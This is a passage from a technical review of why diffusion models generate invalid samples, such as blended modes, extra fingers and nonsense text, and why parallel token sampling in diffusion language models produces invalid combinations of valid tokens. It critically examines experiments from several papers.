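| DPM-OT | 50 | 1.97% | 1.24% |

The measure is crude because a blurred picture of a single animal can get a low-confidence label, while a mixture of two animals can get a confident one. It also can't detect samples between two modes of the same class. Li and colleagues checked it on only 100 real photographs and 50 generated pictures that they considered mixed. For DPM-OT with five evaluations, the number of mixed pictures rises from 699 to 743 when the threshold rises from 10% to 11%. A stricter threshold can't raise the count for the same pictures, so some counts must contain an error or come from different sets of pictures.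 These discrepancies are small compared with the differences between methods.

The results do not show that continuity determines how much mixing occurs. EDM also uses a continuous network, yet its share of mixed pictures is less than a fifth of NCSNv2's. Comparing NCSNv2 with DPM-OT is more informative because both use the same network, but DPM-OT also starts from noisy training images. Since the map returns each stored image equally often, picking a stored image at random and denoising it would produce the same distribution of samples, so the improvement does not require the jump. A simpler explanation is that a moderately noisy image still contains enough information about its class for the network to recover that class.

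Starting from training images also makes copying more likely. DPM-OT had good FID scores on CIFAR-10 (3.78 with five evaluations, against 10.23 for NCSNv2), but a sampler that only copied training images would also do well on FID and on the mode-mixture measure.

In the follow-up paper *Solving Prior Distribution Mismatch in Diffusion Models via Optimal Transport*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), who include some of the same researchers, acknowledge that the discontinuous map generalizes poorly. They smooth it by returning a weighted average of the stored images, with weights proportional to exp((z · yᵢ + hᵢ)/τ). For stored values of −1 and +1, this gives tanh(z/τ), which is also the exact denoiser's output at noise variance τ. With τ = 0.02, the value they chose for their main experiments, about 2.3% of starting points would map to values between −0.9 and 0.9.

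Wang and colleagues then used several starting maps with the same diffusion network. The unsmoothed transport map gave the fewest mixed images on CIFAR-10, and smoothing it increased the number. Starting the network from noisier images increased mixing for every map, and the amount approached that of the ordinary diffusion model. They now attribute mode mixture to excessive generalization, driven by the smoothness of the starting map and the randomness of diffusion sampling.

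## Experiments on blending between modes

Experiments on simple artificial data give strong evidence that diffusion models blend neighbouring modes because the learned score is too smooth. The evidence is weaker for pictures of shapes and hands, because researchers have not shown that the faulty pictures lie between valid ones.

### Three modes on a line

Aithal and colleagues first trained a small network on 50,000 points from their mixture of three narrow Gaussians centred on 1, 2 and 3. Some of the 100 million samples it generated fell between the modes, where there were no training points. These samples became rarer further from the modes, much as in Chen's model of the ramp.

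When Aithal and colleagues moved the third mode from 3 to 4, far fewer samples fell between 2 and 4 than between 1 and 2. To see roughly why distance matters, suppose the modes are 2a apart and the network cannot learn a boundary sharper than some width w. The exact boundary becomes sharper than w when the noise variance falls below about w·a. At that noise level, the midpoint is about √(a/w) noise standard deviations from each mode. If doubling the gap raises this distance from 3 to 4.2 standard deviations, noise becomes more than 100 times less likely to carry a point as far as the midpoint.

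More sampling steps also reduced the number of in-between samples. So did more training data, in tests with 25,000 to 500,000 points, but its effect is hard to separate from that of longer training. Aithal and colleagues trained for 10,000 passes through the data in batches of 10,000, so a set of 50,000 points gave 50,000 updates and a set of 500,000 gave 500,000. The larger sets may have helped mainly because the network was trained for more updates and could learn a sharper boundary.

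### A grid of 25 modes

Aithal and colleagues trained a diffusion model on 100,000 points from 25 two-dimensional Gaussians arranged in a square grid. The samples between modes lay along the lines joining nearest neighbours. In an upright grid these lines are horizontal and vertical, so the pattern could have come from the way the network handles the two coordinates. They therefore repeated the experiment with the grid rotated into a diamond. The samples between modes followed the slanted lines joining nearest neighbours, and none appeared between modes that were at the same height but further apart.

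The structure of the exact score can explain why no samples appear along the longer diagonals. In a square grid of equal Gaussians, the score's component along each axis depends only on the position along that axis. If the learned score is similar, a sample ends in the middle of a square only when it stops short of a mode in both directions. If 1% of samples did so in each direction independently, only 0.01% would do so in both.

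Other groups have reproduced both results. In *Laplacian Score Sharpening for Mitigating Hallucination in Diffusion Models*, Chandran, Anumasa and Liu (2025) drew 100,000 samples from each kind of model and found 250 (0.25%) between the modes on the line and 1,627 (1.6%) in the grid. Bhosale and colleagues found about 0.0052% on the line, where their gaps were much narrower, and 1.2% in the grid.

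*Local Intrinsic Dimension Unveils Hallucinations in Diffusion Models* (Sobieski, Tivnan and colleagues, 2026) reported a rate of 20.2% for a grid. This rate includes every sample more than three standard deviations from the nearest mode, and about 1.1% of points from the true mixture are also that far away. Rates from different papers are therefore not directly comparable.

### Changing only the score

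Aithal and colleagues first compared the learned score with the true one. In roughly the last 20 of the 1,000 noise levels, the true score changed abruptly between modes, while the learned score changed gradually. In their most important experiment, a control, they then ran the sampler with the true score in place of the learned one and found no samples between the modes.

Sampling with the true score instead of the network's estimate produced no invalid samples, which is strong evidence that the network's error causes the blending. The true score was computed for the mixture, not for the 50,000 training points, so the sampler could still generate new points inside each mode rather than only copy the training data. The paper does not say how many samples this run produced, so the result doesn't rule out a very small rate of invalid samples.

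Chandran and colleagues modified a trained network's score by subtracting a small multiple of the score's second derivative, which they estimated by evaluating the network at nearby points. This makes the score steeper between modes and barely changes it elsewhere. When they applied the correction at the last 50 noise levels, the number of samples between modes fell from 250 to 28 on the line and from 1,627 to 365 in the grid. The overall match to the data stayed the same or improved slightly.

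Bhosale and colleagues did the opposite and made the score smoother. They trained networks on their three closely spaced Gaussians and increased the penalty on large weights. As the penalty grew, the learned score became smoother and more samples fell between the modes. Training on fewer points had the same effects.

Their text gives the standard deviation of these Gaussians as 0.35, but their figure and experimental set-up give 0.035. Only the smaller value leaves a gap between the modes under their six-sigma rule.

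A stronger weight penalty can also make the score less accurate near the modes, so this experiment alone does not isolate the effect of the boundary between them. But this experiment, the true-score control and the sharpening experiment together are good evidence that smoothing causes blending in Gaussian mixtures.

### Can the exact score leave samples between modes?

*Why DDIM Hallucinates More Than DDPM* (Ashiq, Arora and colleagues, 2026) disputes part of this explanation and concludes that blending does not require a smoothed score. DDPM is a stochastic sampler, and DDIM is a deterministic one that can use the same trained network. The paper proves that, even with the exact score, a deterministic path can be so close to the midpoint between two modes at low noise that it cannot reach either mode before sampling ends.

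Such paths exist, but they must be extremely rare. Ashiq and colleagues note that the two samplers produce the same distribution with the exact score and infinitely small steps. They classify a sample as in-between if it is more than five standard deviations from every mode but close to a line joining two modes. In a two-dimensional mixture, only about 4 in a million true points are that far from their own mode. The exact deterministic sampler cannot produce in-between samples more often than this, so the proof does not explain a visible difference between the samplers.

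Ashiq and colleagues tested trained models on a grid of 25 Gaussians, drawing 100,000 samples with each sampler. Many more samples fell between modes with the deterministic sampler than with the stochastic one. The difference remained when the deterministic sampler took more steps, so skipping steps is not the main cause. The most likely remaining explanation is that the learned score pushes points away from the midpoint between modes too weakly, and the stochastic sampler's added noise gives them more chances to leave it.

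In a further experiment, Ashiq and colleagues started both samplers on the lines between modes, with nine deterministic steps left. When they started within 15% of the mode spacing from the midpoint, the deterministic sampler stayed between the modes, while the stochastic sampler escaped much more often. Adding a few stochastic steps to the deterministic sampler also helped. The choice of sampler therefore affects how much harm a smoothed score does.

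### Pictures of shapes

For the shapes experiment, Aithal and colleagues made 5,000 training images, each 64 by 64 pixels. Each image has separate columns for a triangle, a square and a pentagon, and each shape appears with probability one half.

About 5% of the generated pictures were invalid, but later experiments found shares from less than 1% to almost 30%. Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Counting Hallucinations in Diffusion Models*, used 30,000 training pictures and a network that counts shapes with over 99.9% accuracy. Unlike Aithal and colleagues, they excluded empty pictures from the training set, so an empty output also counted as an error.

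| Experiment | What counts as invalid | Share of pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Aithal and colleagues | A repeated shape | About 5% |
| Chandran and colleagues | A repeated shape | 6.0% |
| Fu and colleagues, stochastic sampler, 1,000 steps | A repeated shape or an empty picture | 0.64% |
| Fu and colleagues, deterministic sampler, 100 steps | A repeated shape or an empty picture | 2.3% |
| Sobieski and colleagues | A structural fault, according to human annotators | 25.8% |
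| Bhosale and colleagues | A repeated, missing or misplaced shape | 29.5% |

The definitions explain some of the variation, and the amount of training data probably explains more. When Bhosale and colleagues trained on a quarter of their images, the share of invalid samples rose from 29.5% to 89.7%.

Sharpening the score had a less clear benefit here than on the Gaussians. In the experiment by Chandran and colleagues, it lowered the share of pictures with repeated shapes from 6.0% to 2.1% but raised the share of blank pictures from 1.3% to 5.3%. The share of good pictures barely changed, from 92.1% to 92.0%, so the correction reduced one kind of error without bringing more samples to a valid mode.

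### The dispute over representation space

Aithal and colleagues argue that the blending happens in the network's internal encodings, because the faulty pictures contain two solid squares rather than two faint ones. Their evidence is a t-SNE map of the encodings at the network's narrowest layer, in which the two-square pictures lie between the single-square ones.

The map cannot be used to tell a blend from a combination. Suppose one number in the encoding records a square near the top and another records a square near the bottom. The single-square pictures are then at (1, 0) and (0, 1), their blend is at (0.5, 0.5), and a picture with both squares is at (1, 1). The two single-square encodings are 1.41 apart, but (1, 1) is only 1 away from each, so a map that keeps similar pictures close together could place either (1, 1) or (0.5, 0.5) between them.

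The map also doesn't show how the second square arose, because the network might encode a hand-drawn picture of two squares in the same place. And the midpoint between a high square and a low one could just as well represent one square at medium height as two squares.

Repeating the true-score control on the shapes would not settle the question. The exact score would remove the faulty pictures whether the network was blending encodings or drawing the top and bottom of the picture too independently, which is the rival explanation from locality. More informative tests would be to:

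- measure how far the encodings of two-square pictures lie from the straight line between single-square encodings, using all the numbers in the encoding, and compare them with hand-drawn two-square pictures
- set the encoding to the midpoint during denoising and see whether a second square appears
- allow squares at only two heights and vary the distance between them, since blending became rarer in the Gaussian experiments as the modes moved apart

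The closest existing test is in *Mitigating Diffusion Model Hallucinations with Dynamic Guidance*. Each training picture contained one to three copies of the same shape, so any picture with two kinds of shape was invalid. A separate autoencoder compressed the pictures to ten numbers, one of which controlled the shape on the left. The researchers took one invalid picture, varied this number, and estimated the diffusion model's score in that direction. Where the picture contained two kinds of shape, the score was about zero, whereas a correct score would push the sample strongly towards a valid picture.

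We would expect this result from a smoothed score, and it involves a meaningful change to a picture instead of a pixel average. But it covers only one picture and one direction in a different network's representation. A score near zero would also trap a sample that had become invalid for another reason.

The same researchers steered each sample towards its most likely class during sampling, which removed 74% of the invalid pictures. But steering also removed 73% of the invalid pictures on the dataset from Aithal and colleagues, where the classes were the allowed combinations of shapes. The paper notes that an invalid picture in that dataset does not necessarily lie between two classes. The success of steering is therefore not good evidence that the invalid pictures were blends.

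### Hands

Aithal and colleagues also trained a model on 5,000 photographs from a dataset of 190 people opening and closing their hands against a white background. To test their detection method, they labelled 88 generated hands as having five fingers and 40 as having too few or too many.

Aithal and colleagues compare the extra fingers to the second square and write that the hands demonstrate mode interpolation in real data. In their conference slides, they more cautiously call mode interpolation a "potential hypothesis" for the faulty hands of text-to-image models. The experiment supports the more cautious claim, because it shows that a model trained on clear photographs still generates faulty hands but does not measure any point between modes.

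It is also unclear which modes a six-fingered hand would lie between. If every real hand in the data has five fingers, the modes cannot be different finger counts. They could instead be two positions of the same finger, with the model drawing the finger in both. To test this, researchers could find pairs of real hands that differ mainly in the position of one finger. They could then check whether the faulty samples pass between such pairs during denoising, and whether nudging a sample towards one hand in a pair removes the extra finger.

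Some faults fit the blending explanation better than others. *Mitigating Diffusion Model Hallucinations with Dynamic Guidance* describes hands with two thumbs as a blend of the backs of a left and a right hand, which have their thumbs on opposite sides. It also reports hands with five fingers and no thumb, which do not correspond to a blend of the dataset's classes.

Bhosale and colleagues found that hallucinations in images of hands increased with the error in the learned score, which accounted for 44% of the variation (R² = 0.44). They present this as confirmation that the effect of smoothing extends to real images, but they measured the error indirectly. The true score for photographs of hands is unknown, so they added noise to an image and used that noise to calculate the target.

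Even the exact denoiser would have an error by this measure, because it averages over all the images that could have produced the noisy one. The correlation therefore links faulty hands to poor noise prediction in general, not specifically to smoothing between modes.

Sobieski and colleagues call mode interpolation a partial explanation and offer a complementary one. They estimated the "local intrinsic dimension" of generated hands, roughly the number of independent directions in which the model allows a sample to vary. They added a little noise to each finished picture and measured the network's error in predicting that noise. Among 128 generated hands, this measure separated faulty hands from correct ones better than the trajectory variance used by Aithal and colleagues. They conclude that the model lets hands vary in extra ways, such as in the number of fingers.

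This finding is consistent with smoothing. For Chen's ramp between −1 and +1, the same dimension estimate is close to 0 at a training point, where the denoiser removes nearly all the added noise. In the gap it is at least 1, because the smoothed denoiser treats movement along the line as part of the data. A blend would therefore also have too many dimensions. But an extra finger that arose in some other way might also have too many, so the cause can't be determined from this estimate.

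### Latent and text-conditioned models

Many image generators run diffusion on compressed codes instead of pixels. Fu and colleagues found the same kinds of error in these latent models. They trained one on rendered scenes with at most one mug, one apple and one clock, and another on 5,050 photographs of hands. With the stochastic sampler, 5.0% of the generated scenes and 10.8% of the generated hands had the wrong count. With a deterministic sampler using 100 steps, these figures rose to 8.9% and 14.6%.

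More steps helped with shapes and scenes, but not with hands. Going from 25 to 100 deterministic steps raised the share of hands with the wrong number of fingers from 13.0% to 14.6%. Fu and colleagues suggest that the extra steps amplify local inconsistencies, but a simpler explanation for most of the increase is that more hands were clear enough to count. They did not count fingers on badly deformed hands, and the share of these fell from 18.1% to 10.6%. Among the hands they could count, the error rate rose only from 15.8% to 16.3%. Bhosale and colleagues likewise found no clear relationship between the number of steps and illegal positions in generated pictures of chessboards.

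The comparison of model types also gave mixed results. On hands, 23.3% of samples from a pixel model were faulty, compared with 19.7% from a latent model without text and 29.5% from one with a text prompt. On chessboards, 11.7% of the latent model's positions were illegal, compared with 71% of the pixel model's. The models differed in more than the space they ran in, so these figures do not isolate the effect of compression or text.

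Large text-to-image models make similar errors. Fu and colleagues found that changing the sampler and the number of steps affected finger counts in Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium in much the same way as in their own model. Sobieski and colleagues found faults in 77.1% of hands generated by the older Stable Diffusion XL, but this rate is not typical because they chose the prompt for producing clear faults.

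We can't tell from these error rates whether the faulty images are blends. Papers on video generation nevertheless present blending as an established explanation. *When to Lock Attention* (2026) states that hallucinations come from interpolation between nearby modes in representation space, and *Risk Decomposition for Hallucination-Aware Video Sampling* calls mode interpolation common in diffusion models. Both cite Aithal and colleagues, whose evidence for interpolation in representation space is the t-SNE map.

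One experiment tried to change the modes available to a text-to-image model. *Mitigating Diffusion Model Hallucinations with Dynamic Guidance* proposes that a prompt such as "a horse in a field" leads to malformed legs because the model blends different poses. During sampling, a second model used the partly formed image to choose a more specific prompt, such as one for a galloping horse. In a study with 18 participants, the share of Stable Diffusion 2.1 images judged faulty fell from 52.7% to 45.3%. The drop is consistent with blending between poses, but a more detailed prompt also gives the model more information about what to draw, which could reduce errors on its own.

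## Valid parts combined into invalid wholes

Not every invalid sample is a blend. In a recombination, every part occurs in the data and only the whole is invalid.

### Forbidden corners

Suppose a cube's corners have coordinates of +1 or −1, and the data occupy only the four corners where the product of the coordinates is +1: (1, 1, 1), (1, −1, −1), (−1, 1, −1) and (−1, −1, 1). The point (1, 0, 0) is a blend because it lies halfway between (1, 1, 1) and (1, −1, −1). The corner (1, 1, −1) is a recombination because any two of its coordinates occur together in some data point, but no data point has all three.

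A sampler can reach this corner without smoothing. Suppose the denoiser estimates each coordinate only from that coordinate's noisy value. In the training data, each coordinate is +1 or −1 equally often, so the best estimate is tanh(xᵢ/t), the exact denoiser for two points on a line. Every coordinate therefore ends at +1 or −1, and the samples fall equally often on all eight corners, including the four forbidden ones.

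The exact denoiser for the cube uses all three coordinates at once. With aᵢ = tanh(xᵢ/t), its estimate of the third coordinate is

(a₃ + a₁a₂) / (1 + a₁a₂a₃).

For a noisy point at (0.8, 0.9, −0.1) and t = 0.25, estimating the third coordinate's original value from that coordinate alone gives −0.38, which pulls the point towards the forbidden corner. The exact estimate is 0.99, because the first two coordinates almost certainly started at +1, and the third must then also be +1.

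More steps or a sharper denoiser, which help against blending, would change nothing here because tanh(xᵢ/t) is already exact for each coordinate. Gaussian modes blended less when they were further apart, but the share of forbidden corners stays at one half however large the cube is.

### Patches that end on different images

Kamb and Ganguli worked out what happens when a denoiser for images has a similar restriction, so that its output at each pixel depends only on a patch of the noisy image around that pixel. The squared error is a sum over pixels, so we can minimize it for each pixel separately. The best estimate for pixel p is then the average of the training images' values at p, weighted by how likely each image's patch is to lie behind the noisy patch:

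D(x, t) at p = Σᵢ wᵢ(p) · yᵢ(p), with wᵢ(p) proportional to exp(−‖x − yᵢ‖ₚ² / 2t).

Here yᵢ is the i-th training image and ‖·‖ₚ measures distance using only the pixels in the patch around p. If the patch covers the whole image, every pixel has the same weights and the formula gives the exact denoiser.

With smaller patches, the weights can differ from place to place. The positive feedback that draws a whole noisy image towards one training image operates within each patch instead. Neighbouring patches overlap, so they tend to converge to the same training image, but distant patches can converge to different ones. If ten regions of a picture each converged independently to any of 1,000 training images, 10³⁰ results would be possible.

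Kamb and Ganguli call this the local score machine. They also derived a version for convolutional networks, which apply the same filters everywhere in the image. In that version, a patch can come to match a training patch from any position, so an eye could appear where no training image has one. Real networks usually pad the edges of an image with zeros, which reveals the position of patches near the border.

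They then proved that, if sampling converges, each finished pixel has exactly the value of the central pixel of the training patch closest to the generated patch around it. The result is a mosaic of training patches with no averaged pixels. Locality therefore produces new pictures differently from Chen's ramp, which produces double exposures.

Their simplest example has two training images, one all black and one all white, and patches of 3 by 3 pixels. Every generated pixel is black or white, and its colour must match the majority in the patch around it. A single black pixel on white breaks this rule, and so does a black stripe one pixel wide. Stripes at least two pixels wide satisfy it, because at least six of the nine pixels in each patch have the same colour as the centre. For an image 32 pixels wide whose left and right edges join, vertical stripes alone give more than 4.8 million valid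 mosaics.

These mosaics are hallucinations if the two training images are the only valid ones, but they may be good new pictures if other images are valid too. The same reasoning applies to samples between −1 and +1.

### How well the theory predicts real networks

To test the theory, Kamb and Ganguli started a trained network and the local score machine from the same noise and compared the finished pictures. The theory does not predict the patch size, so at each noise level they chose the size that best matched the trained network. The patches were large at high noise and shrank to less than about five pixels across late in sampling.

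They trained networks without attention, the mechanism that lets distant parts of an image influence each other directly. For the best architecture on each of four datasets (MNIST, FashionMNIST, CIFAR-10 and CelebA), they report a median r² between 0.94 and 0.96, where 1 is a perfect match. Some of their more detailed results are lower, such as 0.90 for CIFAR-10. *Towards a Mechanistic Explanation of Diffusion Model Generalization* also combined local denoisers and reproduced network outputs with a lower mean squared error than earlier methods.

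The theory also reproduces the networks' mistakes. The networks trained on FashionMNIST, a dataset of small pictures of clothes, sometimes generated trousers with three legs, tops with three sleeves and shoes with two toes. The local score machine often produced the same faulty garment when it started from the same noise. Late in sampling, pixels more than a few positions apart no longer affect each other, so one part of the picture can develop into a leg regardless of how many legs the picture already has.

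The pictures with two squares could arise in the same way. If the top and bottom of a column develop separately, each can end with a full-strength square. Kamb and Ganguli did not test the shapes or hands data, so their results make this explanation plausible but do not confirm it.

Most modern image models use attention. Kamb and Ganguli took a publicly available CIFAR-10 model with attention and compared 100 of its pictures with the theory's predictions, without adjusting anything. The median r² was 0.77, compared with 0.48 for the exact denoiser, which returns training images. A fair part of any such score therefore comes from a rough match in the layout of light and dark. In the largest group of pictures, the network seemed to have turned the mosaic predicted by the theory into a coherent object, often by smoothing the background and separating it from the foreground. Attention therefore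 appears to repair some inconsistencies, but Kamb and Ganguli don't have a theory of how.

### Locality that comes from the data

Kamb and Ganguli attribute locality to convolutional networks. This cannot be the whole explanation, because transformers have no built-in locality and also generate new images. Even in a U-Net, the usual convolutional design for diffusion, each output can generally depend on the entire image. Lukoianov, Yuan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Locality in Image Diffusion Models Emerges from Data Statistics* that networks learn locality from correlations between pixels.

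Their starting point is the best linear denoiser, known as the Wiener filter. It splits an image into its principal components, which are uncorrelated patterns of variation. If the data have variance v along a component, the filter multiplies the noisy input along it by

v / (v + t).

This is the factor of 1/4 from the one-dimensional Gaussian example, where v was 1 and t was 3.

Two pixels are enough to show how locality arises. Suppose each has variance 1 and their correlation is 0.9. Their sum and difference are then the principal components, with variances of 1.9 and 0.1. Working out the filter gives these estimates of the first pixel:

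| Noise variance t | Weight on the first pixel | Weight on the second pixel |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.37 | 0.28 |
| 0.01 | 0.95 | 0.04 |

At high noise the second pixel is almost as informative as the first, while at low noise the filter barely uses it. If the two pixels were uncorrelated, the filter would give the second no weight at any noise level. In ordinary photographs, correlation fades with distance, so the filter for each pixel covers a patch that shrinks as the noise falls. This calculation uses only the data, but Kamb and Ganguli measured the same pattern in trained networks.

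The data also determine the shape of the patch. On CIFAR-10, where objects appear in many positions, trained networks' estimates for each pixel depended on a compact region around it. On CelebA-HQ, a set of centred portraits, their estimates for one eye also depended on the other eye. Lukoianov and colleagues then imperceptibly edited the training images so that chosen distant pixels became correlated. Networks trained on the edited images used those distant pixels. This experiment is the best evidence for their view because it changes the data but not the architecture.

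The Wiener filter also matched a trained U-Net's predictions better than earlier theories based on modified exact denoisers, including the local score machine. Using the regions calculated from the data in Kamb and Ganguli's formula gave the best match and removed the need to measure a patch size.

Architecture still limits how well a network can structure an image. In Kamb and Ganguli's experiments on 32-by-32 CelebA portraits, one network that could use at most a 17-by-17 region of each image produced less well-structured faces than a U-Net that could use the whole image. In the revised version of their paper, Lukoianov and colleagues say that architecture affects image quality but mainly serves to capture the locality already present in the data.

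A linear filter uses only correlations between pairs of pixels. These correlations are enough to make two eyes match, but not to enforce the rule of the cube, because any two coordinates are uncorrelated and a corner's validity depends on all three.

### Rules that pairs of symbols do not reveal

In *Towards Understanding Text Hallucination of Diffusion Models via Local Generation Bias*, Lu, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested rules of this kind with pictures of symbols, aiming to explain why image models often draw convincing letters but arrange them into nonsense.

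In their parity task, each picture contains a row of 8 or 16 parentheses, with even numbers of left and right ones. This is the cube's rule with more coordinates. They trained a U-Net with attention on half of the valid rows of length 8 (64 rows) and 5% of those of length 16 (about 1,640 rows). A program then read and checked the generated symbols.

The network soon drew clear parentheses, but half of its rows broke the rule, as they would if it had chosen each symbol at random. At length 8 it eventually learned to copy training rows, although 25% of its output was still invalid. At length 16 half of its rows were still invalid at the end of training. A model that draws uniformly from all rows of length 16 would produce a valid row missing from the training set about 47% of the time. Choosing each symbol independently would therefore produce roughly as many useful new rows as hallucinations,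 and nothing in the model would distinguish the two.

Lu and colleagues' other main task used pictures of four handwritten digits, where the sum of the top two must equal the sum of the bottom two. They withheld 200 of the 670 valid combinations from training. Digits chosen independently at random would satisfy the rule about 7% of the time.

| Model | Pictures that satisfy the sum | Valid combinations not in the training set |
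|---|---|---|
| U-Net with attention | 20.6% | Under 0.5% |
| Diffusion transformer | About 90% | Under 0.5% |

Nearly all of the pictures in the transformer's correct 90% repeat combinations from the training set. Digits generated independently would form one of the withheld combinations about 2% of the time, so both models produced valid new sums less often than chance. The models had learned which combinations were in the training set, but they showed no sign of having learned addition.

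### The local dependency ratio

To find out whether the networks handled each symbol separately, Lu and colleagues measured how strongly one region of the output depends on each part of the input. Let J be the matrix of derivatives of the output in region R with respect to all input pixels, and let J_R contain only the columns for pixels inside R. The local dependency ratio is

LDR = average of ‖J_R‖² / ‖J‖²,

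where ‖·‖² is the sum of the squared entries. A ratio of 1 means that the network denoises the region using only the region itself.

On the digit task, the U-Net's ratio for the top-left digit stayed above 0.75 throughout training. The transformer's ratio also started high but fell between 30,000 and 50,000 updates, as its accuracy rose. The U-Net's architecture did not force it to work locally, because it had attention and could have used the other digits.

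A high ratio can be correct. For the two correlated pixels above, the best linear denoiser has a ratio of 0.64 at t = 1 and 0.998 at t = 0.01, where each noisy pixel is already very close to its clean value. To tell whether a network fails to use information it should, we would need to compare its ratio with the exact denoiser's at the same noise level.

This makes the results for large models hard to interpret. Lu and colleagues estimated the ratio for two text-to-image models by adding small perturbations, using the prompt "A blackboard with formulas". The ratio ranged from 0.80 to 0.93 at five points during sampling for FLUX.1-dev. It fell from 0.97 to 0.45 for Stable Diffusion 3.5, and they could not explain the low values near the end. Both models still made spelling mistakes, but nobody knows what ratio a model that spelled correctly would have.

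Lu and colleagues explain the bias towards local estimates by saying that any two symbols in their tasks are independent. This is true for parity but not for the sums. If the top-left digit is 9, for example, the bottom digits must add up to at least 9. Every pair of digits in a valid picture has a correlation of 1/3 or −1/3. The U-Net still got most sums wrong, so networks can miss a rule even when pairs of symbols carry some information about it.

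Stronger correlations seem to help. Lu and colleagues also used rows of parentheses in which every left parenthesis has a matching right one. Such a row always starts with a left parenthesis and ends with a right one, and what can come next depends on what came before. The U-Net at first generated invalid rows too. It later generated valid rows that were not in the training set, and its local dependency ratio fell as it improved.

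A network trained on pictures of 1,000 common English words first generated blurred shapes, then invented words such as "profesing" and "conpient", and finally copies of the training words. Networks trained on Chinese characters similarly combined real components into characters that do not exist.

### Why training starts out local

For parity, Lu and colleagues proved that a network with one hidden layer has trouble learning to use more than one symbol. They represent each symbol as +1 or −1. For each output i, a group of hidden neurons takes in all the noisy symbols x₁ to x_d and estimates the noise in symbol i.

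Suppose that every neuron for output i currently uses only xᵢ. To learn the rule, some neuron would have to start using another symbol, xₖ. Gradient descent changes the weight on xₖ in proportion to the average of

(error in output i) × (slope of the neuron) × xₖ.

The error and the slope depend only on symbol i and its noise. Under the parity rule, xₖ is independent of both and averages 0, so the product also averages 0. The weight on xₖ therefore stays at zero, and a network that starts local remains local.

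A real network starts with small random weights on all the symbols, so the proof needs another step. At first the network's output is almost zero, and each neuron's weights grow exponentially at a rate that depends on which symbols it uses. Lu and colleagues showed that the weights of neurons that use only symbol i grow fastest. These neurons eventually dominate the output, and in a wide enough network the local dependency ratio comes as close to 1 as we like.

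The proof describes only this early stage. When a network with 2,000 hidden neurons was trained on 8 and 16 symbols, the loss fell in three steps. The network first learned the best linear function, then the best function of a single symbol. It stayed local for a long time before it learned something close to the exact answer.

The exact denoiser suggests why the delay should be worse for longer rows. With d symbols, its estimate of the first one is

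(a₁ + a₂a₃⋯a_d) / (1 + a₁a₂⋯a_d).

The product a₂a₃⋯a_d contains all the information the other symbols give about the first. If each factor is 0.5, the product is 0.25 for three symbols but only 0.00003 for 16. In a long row, the rule helps estimate the first symbol only when nearly all the others are clear and the first is still in doubt. A network that does not use the rule therefore loses very little accuracy on most training examples, much as it loses little by smoothing a boundary that few noisy points reach.

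### Filling in several words at once

Diffusion language models can combine valid parts into invalid wholes even if the network is perfect. Most of these models use masks instead of Gaussian noise. Generation starts with a row of masks, and the network estimates the probability of each possible token (a word or piece of a word) at every position. The sampler fills in some positions, runs the network again on the partly completed text, and repeats until no masks remain.

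Filling in several positions per run makes these models fast, but the sampler then chooses each token separately. *ParallelBench* (Kang, Galim and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a two-word answer that is equally likely to be "New York" or "Mexico City". A perfect network gives "New" and "Mexico" a probability of one half each in the first position, and does the same for "York" and "City" in the second. Independent choices then produce "New York", "New City", "Mexico York" and "Mexico City" equally often, so half of the answers are wrong. If the sampler instead fills in the first word and runs the network again, the second word is always right.

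Generating several tokens in one step is like generating an image in one step, which gives a blurred average. Tokens such as "York" and "City" have no average, so a token sampler instead produces an invalid combination of individually valid tokens.

The size of the problem depends on how strongly the tokens depend on each other. Kang and colleagues measure this by the conditional total correlation. For an output Y with tokens y₁, y₂, …, and a prompt X, it is

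C(Y|X) = Σᵢ H(yᵢ|X) − H(Y|X),

where H is entropy, measured here in bits. The sum is the uncertainty about each token on its own, and H(Y|X) is the uncertainty about the whole output. In the city example, each word has 1 bit of uncertainty, but so does the pair, so C is 1 + 1 − 1 = 1 bit. The parity rule also has a total correlation of 1 bit, however long the row is.

If a model fills in all the tokens in one step, then

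KL(data ‖ model) ≥ C(Y|X),

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the model's distribution is from the data's. A perfect network reaches this limit but cannot go below it. With several steps, the limit is the sum of the total correlations within each group of tokens that the sampler fills in together, given everything filled in earlier. Kang and colleagues proved that the best possible limit never rises when the sampler takes more steps, and that it is zero when the sampler fills in one token at a time.

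For simple tasks, the limit gives an error rate. If all valid outputs are equally likely in both the data and the model, a model that reaches the limit produces a valid output with probability 2^(−C). The following figures are for an ideal model that samples five list items in one step.

| Task | Total correlation | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Copy the list | 0 bits | 100% |
| Replace the item at a given position | 0 bits | 100% |
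| Replace one item, chosen at random | 1.29 bits | 41% |
| Shuffle the list | 4.70 bits | 3.8% |

Shuffling is hard because no item can repeat. Five independent choices from five items have 3,125 possible outcomes, and only 120 of these contain every item once.

Filling in two items per step is better but still unreliable. With four items, the first two choices differ with probability 3/4. The network then runs again, and the remaining two choices differ with probability 1/2, so the success rate is 37.5%. For 20 items, the rate is about 18%, and it approaches zero as the list grows. Kang and colleagues fine-tuned LLaDA 1.5, an open diffusion language model with 8 billion parameters, on these tasks and found that its accuracy followed the formula.

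### Why confidence is a poor guide

A common remedy is to fill in only the positions where the network is confident. When shuffling with five items left, no item has a probability above 1/5, so a sampler that requires more than 50% confidence fills in only one position. It continues one position at a time and always produces a valid order.

The same threshold fails when the task is to replace one item at random. In a list of ten, each item has a 90% chance of staying the same, so the network is 90% confident at every position that it should copy the original. A sampler that picks the most likely token wherever confidence exceeds 50% fills in the whole list at once and replaces nothing. The threshold would have to be at least 90%, and higher for longer lists. The completed list is always wrong even though each choice is likely to be right, because confidence does not measure dependence between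 tokens.

Kang and colleagues found the same pattern in their benchmark of 17 more realistic tasks, which include managing a queue of customers, writing sentences and solving puzzles. When LLaDA 1.5 generated one token at a time, it correctly replaced a customer at a given position less than half the time, and filling in more tokens per step reduced its accuracy only a little. It replaced a random customer almost perfectly one token at a time, but its accuracy fell quickly as it filled in more tokens per step. The model's limited ability caused the errors on the first task, while the errors on the second came from the sampler filling in several tokens at once.

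In the writing tasks, the model's grammar was nearly perfect when it generated one token at a time and got worse when it filled in several at once. The decline was smallest for paraphrasing, because the original text leaves few choices open, and largest for writing a sentence around several unrelated words. In the puzzles, the model did better at Latin squares, which have many valid solutions, than at Sudoku, which has one, but this advantage disappeared when it filled in several cells at once.

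The commercial model Mercury showed the same weakness. It reversed lists of up to 20 names almost perfectly, but its accuracy at shuffling them dropped sharply as the lists grew. Ordinary language models, which generate one token at a time, did better at shuffling than at reversing.

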